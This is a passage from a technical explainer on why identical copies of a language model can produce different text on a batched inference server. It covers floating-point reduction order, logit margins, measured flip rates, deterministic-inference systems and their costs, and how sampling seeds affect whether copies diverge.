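
Copies that don't share every batch have more ways to differ, and on a busy server a small difference in arrival time can separate them. If copy 2 arrives one pass after copy 1, they go through prefill alongside different requests. They may share every batch after that, but copy 2 is always one token behind. It computes its 50th token one pass after copy 1 does, and another request may have finished in between, which changes the batch.

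The token limit can have the same effect when both copies' prompts arrive at once, if it leaves room for all of one prompt but only part of the other. A server that runs out of cache memory may interrupt one copy and recompute its text later. An operator with many users also runs the same model on several servers. If the two copies go to different servers, they run alongside different requests and with different cached histories.

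Different requests alongside a copy don't guarantee a different result. If kernels are position-invariant and each row's result is independent of the other rows' values, a copy gets the same bits from any two batches of the same shape, even if the batches have no other request in common. Padding and low traffic both make equal shapes more likely. Two copies on two idle servers each run in a batch of one, and if their caches are in the same state, they do exactly the same arithmetic. The single-request runs with prefix reuse off in *Same Request, Different Answer* met these conditions, and they produced identical tokens. Other requests therefore cause the least variation when a server is quiet, which is also when it may be running only the copies themselves.

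## How a last-bit difference becomes a different text

Two copies can compute different logits and still write the same text. Greedy decoding picks only the top-scoring token, so a small error changes the text only if it puts a different token first. After that, the copies continue from different texts and stay different even without further rounding differences.

### When an error changes the token

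Let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits at some step of one run. The gap between them is the margin, g = z₁ − z₂. A second run computes the same step in a different reduction order, which changes the gap by δ. The runner-up takes the lead if

g + δ < 0.

So the error can change the token only if it erases the margin g, the highest logit's lead over the runner-up. If no logit moves by more than ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε, which happens when the leader falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε. The token therefore can't change if g > 2ε. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) extends this to whole texts by induction: if the margin exceeds 2ε at every step up to step T, two runs of one prompt produce the same first T tokens.

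Suppose the copies in the two-task example are about to name a task. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Copy 1 computes a logit of 12.5 for A and 12.4375 for B, so it chooses A. In copy 2, a different order of addition moves each logit by one step, A down to 12.4375 and B up to 12.5, so it chooses B. If copy 1's logit for B had been 12.25, the same two errors would have left A ahead in both copies. With only these two tokens to choose from, that margin of 0.25 gives A a probability of just 56% at temperature 1, so greedy copies can all choose A even when the model is close to undecided.

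Yuan, Li and colleagues report the probabilities from a case in which the model's most likely next word changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a difference of about 0.125 in log-probability. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

### How often tokens flip

Most steps are far from a tie. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin at 2.6 million generated tokens and found medians between 4 and 19, depending on the model. About 1% of the margins were below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. Moving from one type of GPU to another changed the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16, and where two GPUs' texts first differed, the median margin was 0.125. For small values, the share of steps with a margin below a given value is roughly proportional to that value. Errors a tenth as large therefore cause about a tenth as many flips, but only exact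 agreement rules flips out.

Flips in the batching test in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* were also concentrated at small margins. All 62 occurred at margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of steps had margins that small, and fewer than one in twenty of those steps flipped. A separate comparison of number formats, again over 32,640 steps, produced 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

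*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched requests with a batch-invariant reference run, using five models and three sets of mathematics and coding problems. It counted only the steps up to the first difference in each text, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. The batched run chose a different token at between 0.3% and 1.3% of these steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was about the same in batches of identical prompts (0.48%) as in mixed batches (0.53%).

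Small rates add up over a long text. If each token flips independently with probability p, a text of L tokens changes with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

At p = 0.5%, the chance that the texts differ is about 5% for 10 tokens, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how many problems would produce different texts. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured share, so the formula gives a fair but somewhat high estimate.

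Measurements on short texts are consistent with this account. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), running prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150 greedy texts within 128 tokens, a rate of a little under 1% per token. The study also tested the checking step of speculative decoding, a technique in which a server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them in one pass. Checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of the texts. That share was 41% for school mathematics problems and 81% for easy science questions, perhaps because there are fewer natural ways to write out a calculation.

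These rates may not hold in other set-ups. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, batching changed the margin at about 54% of steps when the texts were 256 tokens long, but at no steps when they were 512 tokens long, because the kernels happened to use the same reduction order for every batch size tested at that length. A change in text length could therefore remove the only source of difference between two copies, even if nobody changed the kernels.

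Near-ties don't explain every flip. In four of the models Chu and colleagues tested, the new token was one of the two leading candidates at least 94% of the time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, this was true of only 70% of flips, and in about 10% the new token wasn't among the top 50 candidates. Errors changed a leading logit by up to about 0.5 in the smallest Llama model and up to 4.2 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a margin that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

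### Do errors build up before the first flip?

Yuan and colleagues describe long texts as diverging because rounding errors accumulate from token to token until they are big enough to matter. Chu and colleagues looked for such a build-up in the key-value cache and did not find one. The difference between the batched run and the reference stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82.

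They also tried to undo the divergence by restoring the reference token's keys and values at each flip and letting the batched run continue. In all four models, an average of between 0.9 and 2.4 repairs per text recovered the whole reference text. Correcting one position at a time should not have worked so well if errors had been building up throughout the cache. Gond and colleagues also find that whole texts diverge mainly because of what the model generates after the first inconsistent token. Long texts diverge more often because they contain more near-ties.

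After a flip, the server adds a different token to each copy's input. The keys and values for that token then differ, and so does everything the model computes from them, as if someone had edited a word in one copy's prompt. Even exact arithmetic from then on would not make the copies identical again.

Within a single forward pass, though, small errors can grow. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, added tiny numbers to the vectors that represent a prompt and tracked the effect through the layers. Most of the smallest changes disappeared in rounding, but a few grew enormously. They then constructed a near-tie between tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and mapped which token scored highest across a fine grid of perturbations. The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points, and the map contained roughly 800 separate regions. *Chaos in reason* (2026)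 likewise reports signs that models that reason step by step show deterministic chaos, in which a fixed rule magnifies tiny differences.

This close to a tie, the winner is hard to predict, even though the same input and reduction order always produce the same winner. Islam and colleagues' perturbations were artificial, however. A server switches between a limited number of reduction orders, so it doesn't produce a fine grid of errors. In the fine-tuning study, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same error statistics, which suggests that the kernels used the same reduction order for all three.

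### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, so the variation came from how the server batched the requests.

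Most of the variety comes from splits after token 103. Even if the 8 texts that mention New York City all differed from each other, the other 992 would still include at least 72 distinct versions. Two texts picked at random would differ somewhere in the 1,000 tokens at least 92% of the time, but at token 103 only about 1.6% of the time.

This result comes from one prompt on one model, and other prompts can behave quite differently. Verma's single prompt to Qwen3 8B produced the same text when it ran alone and when it ran among 128 mixed requests.

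### Twelve hardware and batch settings

Yuan and colleagues ran a broader test in June 2025. They used greedy decoding to run four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and coding problems. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and two were ordinary chat models. Each model ran in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

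The largest spread in accuracy came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. In BF16, the model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. The paper's abstract calls this "up to 9% variation", but the gap between the best and worst settings must have been larger. The length of the model's response to a given problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens when responses were limited to 32,768 tokens. For the two chat models, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average standard deviations were 119 and 211 tokens.

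The next table covers MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It gives the share of problems on which the 12 texts were not all identical, followed by the average position of the first difference.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6%, token 65 | 86.0%, token 395 | 5.8%, token 1,826 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100%, token 77 | 87.8%, token 463 | 6.0%, token 1,855 |
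| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2%, token 104 | 37.6%, token 268 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6%, token 38 | 36.0%, token 285 | 9.2%, token 1,510 |

The paper's FP32 figures are not fully consistent. The main text gives 2.2% where the table for the first model has 5.8%, and a separate table records no divergence at all for Qwen2.5. The effect of precision is still clear. The reasoning models usually diverge within the first hundred tokens in BF16 and rarely diverge at all on these problems in FP32. On the hardest coding problems, however, 24% and 30% of the reasoning models' texts still varied in FP32.

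*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) also isolates precision as the cause. For three models in FP16, generation with the key-value cache always diverged from generation that recomputed everything, but no tokens flipped in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues' results overstate how quickly two copies on one service would separate. The table gives the first token at which any of the 12 runs differs from the others, and a single pair will usually stay identical for longer. The settings also vary both hardware and batch size, while only the batch and the cache can separate two copies on the same type of machine.

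### Can training widen the margins?

If flips need small margins, a model with fewer near-ties should flip less often. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tests this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)).

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the margin is at least m and grows as the margin falls below m. The researchers set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching caused in the gap.

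The main experiment compared a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned with the penalty, to the same model fine-tuned without it. The training data was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model answered test questions one at a time and in batches of 32.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose text changed | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Flips in about 30,000 steps | 197 | 128 |
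| Median margin at a flip | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty cut the flip rate from roughly 0.7% to 0.4% of steps, but it also lowered accuracy by almost three points. It made near-ties rarer without changing the hardware errors, so the remaining near-ties flipped as easily as before. The largest margin at which a token flipped was 0.5 without the penalty and 0.625 with it.

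The benefit was also narrow. After the model was trained on mathematics, its answers to programming problems diverged slightly more than before. Three of the smaller models tested, two GPT-2 models and Pythia, did not benefit at the recommended margin. None of the trained models had more than about half a billion parameters, so the effect on modern large models is unknown.

Training can also change the flip rate unintentionally. In another test, ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty reduced flips by 22%, because the model became more confident about that kind of text. An early version of the penalty increased flips, because it favoured the correct token instead of the model's own first choice and so lifted lower-ranked tokens into near-ties with the top-ranked one. An operator who relies on accidental flips to separate copies could therefore get fewer flips from the next version of the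 model.

### Different wording or a different decision

Most of the measurements above count any change in wording, but two copies that need to divide work have to reach different decisions. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different texts but compatible answers to the question of where Feynman was born. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. Every version was correct, and they differed only in things like variable names, comments and the order of the code.

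On MATH500, Yuan and colleagues also found that the text often changed while accuracy changed little. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different texts for 99.6% of the problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The standard deviation understates how many answers changed, since one problem can go from right to wrong while another goes from wrong to right. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, from 2024, in which final answers were much more stable than the raw text, although accuracy on some tasks still varied by more than ten points.

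*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model as a judge that assigns each case one of several labels. Two reruns at temperature 0 gave the same outcome label in 96.7% and 93.3% of cases. Rewriting the judge's prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect. Chance-corrected agreement was above 0.9 between reruns but fell to 0.68 with the new wording. A small deliberate difference in the prompts may therefore separate two copies more often than accidental differences in rounding.

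*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool-using agents with compressed models, provides the closest match to two copies with one prompt. It includes 180 pairs of runs at temperature 0, and each pair shared the same prompt, tools and step limit. The raw outputs were identical in 100 pairs and differed in 80, 43 of them from the agent's first step. Some differences affected what the agents did, such as when one member of a pair took another route to the same tools or left out the format needed to call a tool. Batching may not be the cause, because some kernels for compressed weights give varying results even with identical batches.

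An agent that works for many steps has more chances to turn a change of wording into a change of action. If one copy runs a slightly different command, it gets back different output, which becomes part of its next input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In ten attempts at the full set at temperature 0, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. The spread was about as wide when the agent sampled its tokens at random. Across the whole experiment, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different solution strategies. Some of this variation may come from the tools, whose output and timing can also differ between runs.

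In the two-task example, the chance of a collision therefore depends heavily on how each copy reaches its decision. If both copies name a task immediately, only the margin between A and B at that token matters, and a clear preference for A produces a collision almost every time. If each copy writes a 1,000-token plan first, their wording will probably diverge on a busy server. But if the prompt contains a good reason to start with A, both copies are still likely to choose A.

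## Making inference deterministic, and what it costs

Rounding can make two copies diverge only if other requests can change the order in which their server does arithmetic. Since September 2025, engineers have built several systems that prevent this, mainly to make results repeatable. Zhang and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the uses that need determinism, because variation in one model can spread to the others and make faults hard to trace.

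### Why engineers want identical results

Developers struggle to find the cause of a wrong answer they can't reproduce, and Gond and colleagues point out that some bugs appear only with particular batches. When software teams rerun old tests after a change, random variation makes it hard to tell whether the change broke anything. Cooper and colleagues add that firms in finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response for an audit. Variation can also change evaluation scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes across repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings.

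In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually a fast program such as vLLM generates the answers, and the trainer is a separate program. The basic update formula assumes that the answers came from exactly the model it updates, a condition called on-policy training. But the generator and the trainer use different kernels, and often different numbers of GPUs, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights.

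A common correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = π_trainer / π_sampler,

the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs give it. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.48, then w is 0.96. If the programs agree bit for bit, w is always 1.

Thinking Machines compared three versions of a training run on mathematics problems, starting from a Qwen 2.5-VL model. With neither the correction nor bitwise agreement, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the gap between the two programs' probabilities spiked. With the correction, training went smoothly, although the gap (measured as KL divergence) stayed around 0.001. Training also went smoothly without the correction when the two programs agreed bitwise, which made the gap exactly zero.

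Zhang and colleagues report that bitwise agreement improved final results when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K using four L40S GPUs. The model's final first-attempt success rate was 73% with bitwise agreement, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. The model was small and the problems were easy, so the gain may not carry over to larger runs.

### Fixing the order of every sum

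Thinking Machines solves this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. On a single GPU, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention need such kernels, because the other operations handle each number separately.

The normalization kernel assigns each row to a single core, however few rows there are. Small batches leave some cores idle but finish quickly anyway.

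For matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every shape, and never uses Split-K. Thinking Machines reports that it is about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on an H100. For one matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion.

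Attention is harder, because decode often needs split-KV to keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines fixes the length of each split instead of the number of splits. A stored text of 1,000 tokens becomes three splits of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might make four of 250. The cuts stay in the same places regardless of how many tokens the server processes at once. The server also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel always works on one continuous text.

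In a speed test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, default vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first, and 42 with a better attention kernel. Going from 26 to 42 seconds is a 61.5% increase in time and a 38% drop in throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible AI systems, mistakenly gives the throughput penalty as about 61.5%. The same paper reports that SGLang's developers reduced the overhead to about 34% by replaying recorded sequences of kernels.

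vLLM and SGLang now both offer a deterministic mode based on this approach. Because every request in a batch goes through the same kernels, a single request that needs determinism slows down all the others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang, one of which needed a deterministic result. Switching on the deterministic mode cut the server's total output from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. In Zhao and colleagues' test of vLLM's mode, one decode step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

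The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoids some of this loss in the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its kernels give up Split-K, but it has two attention kernels for decode. *Vosti* explains that one uses a single core for each text when there are enough texts to fill the GPU, and the other spreads each text over several cores when there are not. Both add in the same order, so the server can switch between them and still get bitwise identical results, with overhead that DeepSeek calls negligible. Batch invariance therefore doesn't necessarily require a single kernel, as long as the order of addition is fixed.

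*Detent* (2026) makes the choice among existing batch-invariant kernels independent of the batch. It works with vLLM and SGLang on several GPUs, and its title gives the speed as "near-stock", or close to that of the unmodified programs. Someone still has to write the kernels. Gond and colleagues consider this a heavy burden because each new model or GPU may need its own kernels. Bao and colleagues want AI agents to write kernels that are correct, batch-invariant and fast.

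### One order for any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels alone can't keep results the same when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues' Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK) solve this by arranging the partial sums in one fixed tree. With eight partial sums, the order is always

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one pair. The GPUs then combine their totals along the same tree, so every addition has the same inputs in each case.

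In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered AIME 2024 problems in 12 settings, covering 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, using random sampling with fixed seeds. Ordinary inference produced 12 different texts per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone produced 7.87 on average, and adding TBIK reduced this to one.

With batch-invariant kernels, the batch size made no difference on one or two GPUs, but it still mattered on four or eight. If all three batch sizes give different texts on four and on eight GPUs, the total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, which matches the middle figure. Ring all-reduce could cause this pattern, since its order of addition can't affect the result with only two GPUs.

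### Fixing the shape of the batch

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the shapes of the batches instead. Most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, so a request's result stays the same as long as the batch always has the same shape. Their system, CoRun, prefills each prompt on its own, so the shape depends only on that prompt. It then pads every decode batch to the same size (256 requests in their tests) with dummy tokens. Split-KV and ring all-reduce are not position-invariant, so CoRun turns off split-KV during decode and replaces ring all-reduce with a fixed tree. It also ties the state of the random-number generator to each request.

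For a prompt x and a seed s, CoRun guarantees that

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′),

where Y is the output, C is the set of other requests, p is the position in the batch and a is the order of arrival. The weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs must stay the same. The proof is an induction much like Angluin's.

To test the guarantee, the researchers ran each of 32 prompts alone and in a batch of 32, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. On each of three large models, every prompt produced the same text both ways. The texts were at most 8 tokens long, so there were few chances for a token to flip. But the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is a much stricter test.

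Padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. With one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when the batch was padded to more than 64 places. It therefore suits large offline jobs better than a chat service with changing demand.

Another system, BlockLock, keeps the shapes constant for one protected request, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026). That paper studies image generation and reports that nobody appears to have evaluated a comparable fix for image generators.

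### Checking the text afterwards

Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 lets the server generate text with ordinary batches and corrects any differences later. It works in four steps:

1. The server generates a short run of tokens as usual.
2. It puts them through the model again in a pass of fixed shape, which gives the reference tokens.
3. It keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the reference token at that point and discards the rest.
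4. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass.

Suppose the server has generated three tokens and only the first matches the reference. It keeps that token, adds the reference version of the second and continues from there. Every check yields at least one final token, and users see only final tokens.

With LLM-42, a user can ask for determinism on one request without affecting the kernels that serve the others. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than without determinism. Results are mixed for workloads where every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode, because frequent checks took up most of the running time.

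LLM-42 can't yet share cached text between requests or between turns of a conversation, a serious limitation for agents, which take most of their prompts from the cache. LLM-42 also doesn't work with speculative decoding. MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, saves time by checking only steps with small margins, so its reliability depends on how well the margin threshold suits the model.

### The same result on different GPUs

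The systems described so far do not guarantee the same bits on different GPU models, such as an A100 and an H100. To make such differences rare, Yuan, Li and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. The order of addition still varies between GPUs, and when Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100, up to 0.51% of the problems in a benchmark produced different texts.

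Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions in the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its stored weights and does most of its arithmetic. It uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction that follows a published standard instead of tensor cores, whose rounding differs between hardware generations. The kernel divides each sum based only on the shape of the multiplication and always adds the parts in the same order.

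In seven test cases, the linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs. The system leaves attention, normalization and the sampler unchanged. Across three models and four benchmarks, only one problem produced different texts, a difference the researchers traced to attention on the H100. If operators adopted such a system, differences between types of GPU would mostly stop causing copies to diverge.

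### Do the production modes work?

*Vosti* repeated its four bitwise tests with the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang switched on. It tested each program with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang with Triton matched in every batching and chunking test, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between decode and prefill.

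With Gemma 3 4B, every combination failed some comparisons in every test. The table gives the number that matched.

| Deterministic mode | Batching | Chunking | Decode or prefill | Cached or cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
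| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Some of the FA3 mismatches come from an attention mask that depends on the longest text in the batch. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode. In vLLM's Triton kernel, how the server divides a prompt affects which fully masked blocks the kernel visits, and visiting one can change later rounding. The researchers say these mismatches need not be bugs, since a mode can be batch-invariant in one configuration without covering chunking or cache reuse.

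Two copies of Gemma can therefore still produce different logits with a deterministic mode on. Two new copies of Llama on SGLang with Triton should match until the server recomputes or reuses cached text for one of them.

*Vosti* also presents an engine with a formal proof of determinism. The paper defines a system as deterministic if any two requests with the same model, platform, prompt and initial sampler state get the same logits and tokens at every position that both reach.

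The first part of the proof, on the engine, shows that every stored key and value equals what the server would get by recomputing the text from the beginning, whatever has happened in the cache. The second, on the kernels, shows that each token goes through the same operations in the same order in any batch. Together they imply that the logits depend only on the request's own text.

The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. Its proof is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the engine, and holds only if the compiler and the GPU work as expected. The proof shows only that the results are repeatable, not that they are correct.

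### Guarantees and costs compared

| System | What it holds fixed | Not covered | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of sums at any batch size | Other GPU types and counts; some models and kernels | 24–36% less throughput than default (Llama 3.1 8B, H100) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Order of sums at any batch size | Other GPU types and counts; some models and kernels | Up to 74% less throughput than default (tests on Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3) |
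| TBIK | One tree of sums for 1 to 8 GPUs | Other GPU types | 22–63% more latency than default (Qwen3-8B, four H20s) |
| CoRun | Shape of each prefill and decode batch | Other GPU types and counts | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's mode (same three large models) |
| LLM-42 | Shape of the checking pass | Shared cached text; speculative decoding | 2% less throughput than default with 1 of 11 requests deterministic (Llama 3.1 8B, H100) |
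| Vosti | Kernels, their settings and cached values | Several GPUs; mixture-of-experts models | 1.36–3.19 times the decode throughput of vLLM's mode (H200) |
| ReproFuse | Order of sums in linear layers on three GPU types | Attention, normalization and sampler | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast (three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters) |

The figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Vosti, for example, is much faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at decode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels also varies widely. Zhang and colleagues measured 10–33% extra latency from SGLang's kernels, far less than the worst result for vLLM.

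### Does determinism hide useful variation?

In January 2026, Joshi and colleagues argued that determinism should not be the norm for deploying or evaluating language models. A model defines a probability distribution over answers, and they said that fixing one answer per prompt hides the rest of that distribution, including other lines of reasoning, the model's uncertainty and rare harmful responses.

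One of their experiments tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. They reworded the questions in ways that should not change the correct answers, then divided each model's average accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. In the deterministic condition, the model answered once at temperature 0. In the sampling condition, it answered ten times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 in the deterministic condition and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling.

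This experiment compares greedy decoding with sampling, so it doesn't test batch-invariant kernels. It also gives one condition ten attempts and the other one, so some of the gain may come from the vote. A deterministic server could run the sampling condition just as well, because ten requests with different seeds would still get varied answers. Repeating the experiment with the same seeds would give the same ten answers. CoRun's guarantee and the definition in *Vosti* both allow random sampling, and Zhang and colleagues used it in their tests. Their reinforcement learning also depends on sampling, because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt.

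Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, but their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling. They also accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression tests and exact on-policy reinforcement learning.

Their argument is much stronger as a warning against relying on one greedy answer. If a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time when sampled, a single greedy run may not reveal it, while 300 independent samples have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. That is a good reason to sample more often, but not to keep accidental rounding differences, which mostly bring out nearly tied answers, at a rate that depends on the server's load. Gond and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the paper, that users should be able to choose determinism for each request.

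### Identical copies on a deterministic server

The accidental differences could be useful, for example, when copies have to divide work. The definition in *Vosti* covers any two requests, including two running on the same server at the same time. Suppose both copies in the two-task example have the same prompt and either share a seed or decode greedily. If copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 also chooses A, even if it starts later, runs in different batches or loses its cached text. One copy may be ahead of the other, but their tokens match up to the point both have reached.

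With deterministic inference, Angluin's argument applies to a busy server as well as an idle one. Where the guarantee holds, identical copies behave identically until they receive different inputs or seeds. An operator who turns on a deterministic mode to make a team of agents easier to debug may find that agents that used to diverge all start on the same task. With LLM-42, the operator could leave determinism off for those agents' requests and again rely on accidental differences to separate them.

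## Sampling seeds and random choices by the model

A deterministic server keeps two copies identical only if they also draw the same random numbers. Copies that draw independent random numbers can diverge at the first uncertain token, even with identical rounding. Whether the numbers are independent depends on how the server seeds its random-number generators and which requests share a generator.

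### From a seed to a token

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Inverse cumulative distribution function (inverse-CDF) sampling lays these probabilities end to end. A covers the range from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8 and C from 0.8 to 1. The sampler takes a number u between 0 and 1 from the generator and picks the token whose range contains it. If u is 0.62, it picks B.

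The Gumbel-max method takes a separate random number uᵢ for each token and picks the token with the smallest value of

−ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ.

If the numbers for A, B and C are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.60, the values are 1.83, 1.19 and 2.55, so the sampler again picks B, which has the smallest value. Dividing by the probability tends to give likely tokens small values, and the sampler picks each token with exactly its own probability. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) note in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* that this method is already common in machine learning, including for generating text.

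With either method, the same probabilities and the same random numbers always give the same token.

### Which requests share random numbers

A server can use one random number generator for all its requests, tie random numbers to positions in the batch, or give each request its own generator. This choice determines which copies get the same random numbers.

| Random numbers belong to | Two copies in one batch | Two copies on two servers with the same seed |
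|---|---|---|
| The server | Different numbers | Same numbers while the servers have had identical traffic |
| A place in the batch | Different numbers | Same numbers if the copies have the same place at the same step |
| The request | Same numbers if the requests have the same seed | Same numbers if the requests have the same seed |

Zhao and colleagues gave each request in CoRun its own random number generator because requests change positions in the batch as others finish. If each generator were tied to a position instead, a request that moved would get different random numbers from then on, even if its logits were unchanged.

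Per-request seeds help make sampling repeatable, but they also make it easy to keep copies identical by mistake. If an operator sets the same seed in every agent's requests, all the agents get the same random numbers, even when their requests run in the same batch.

### Copies with independent random numbers

If two copies compute the same probabilities and draw independently, both pick token i with probability pᵢ². They therefore pick the same token with probability

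Σᵢ pᵢ².

In the example, two copies choose the same token with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Even when a model is nearly certain, the copies soon separate. If the probabilities at every step were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, two copies would agree about 96% of the time at each step, but only about 45% of pairs would still match after 20 tokens and 2% after 100. This 4% chance of separating per step is several times the rate at which batching alone changed greedy tokens in the tests by Chu and colleagues.

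### Copies with the same random numbers

With a shared seed, the copies can differ only if rounding changes their probabilities. Suppose copy 1 computes 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200, and copy 2 computes 0.501, 0.300 and 0.199. The usual measure of the gap between two such distributions is the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0.001 here.

With inverse-CDF sampling, copy 1's token ranges meet at 0.500 and 0.800, and copy 2's at 0.501 and 0.801. The copies pick different tokens only if their shared random number u falls between one of copy 1's boundaries and the matching boundary in copy 2, which happens with probability 0.002. This probability can be higher when there are more tokens. With ten equally likely tokens, moving 0.001 of probability from the last token to the first in one copy shifts all nine boundaries by 0.001, so the copies differ with probability 0.009.

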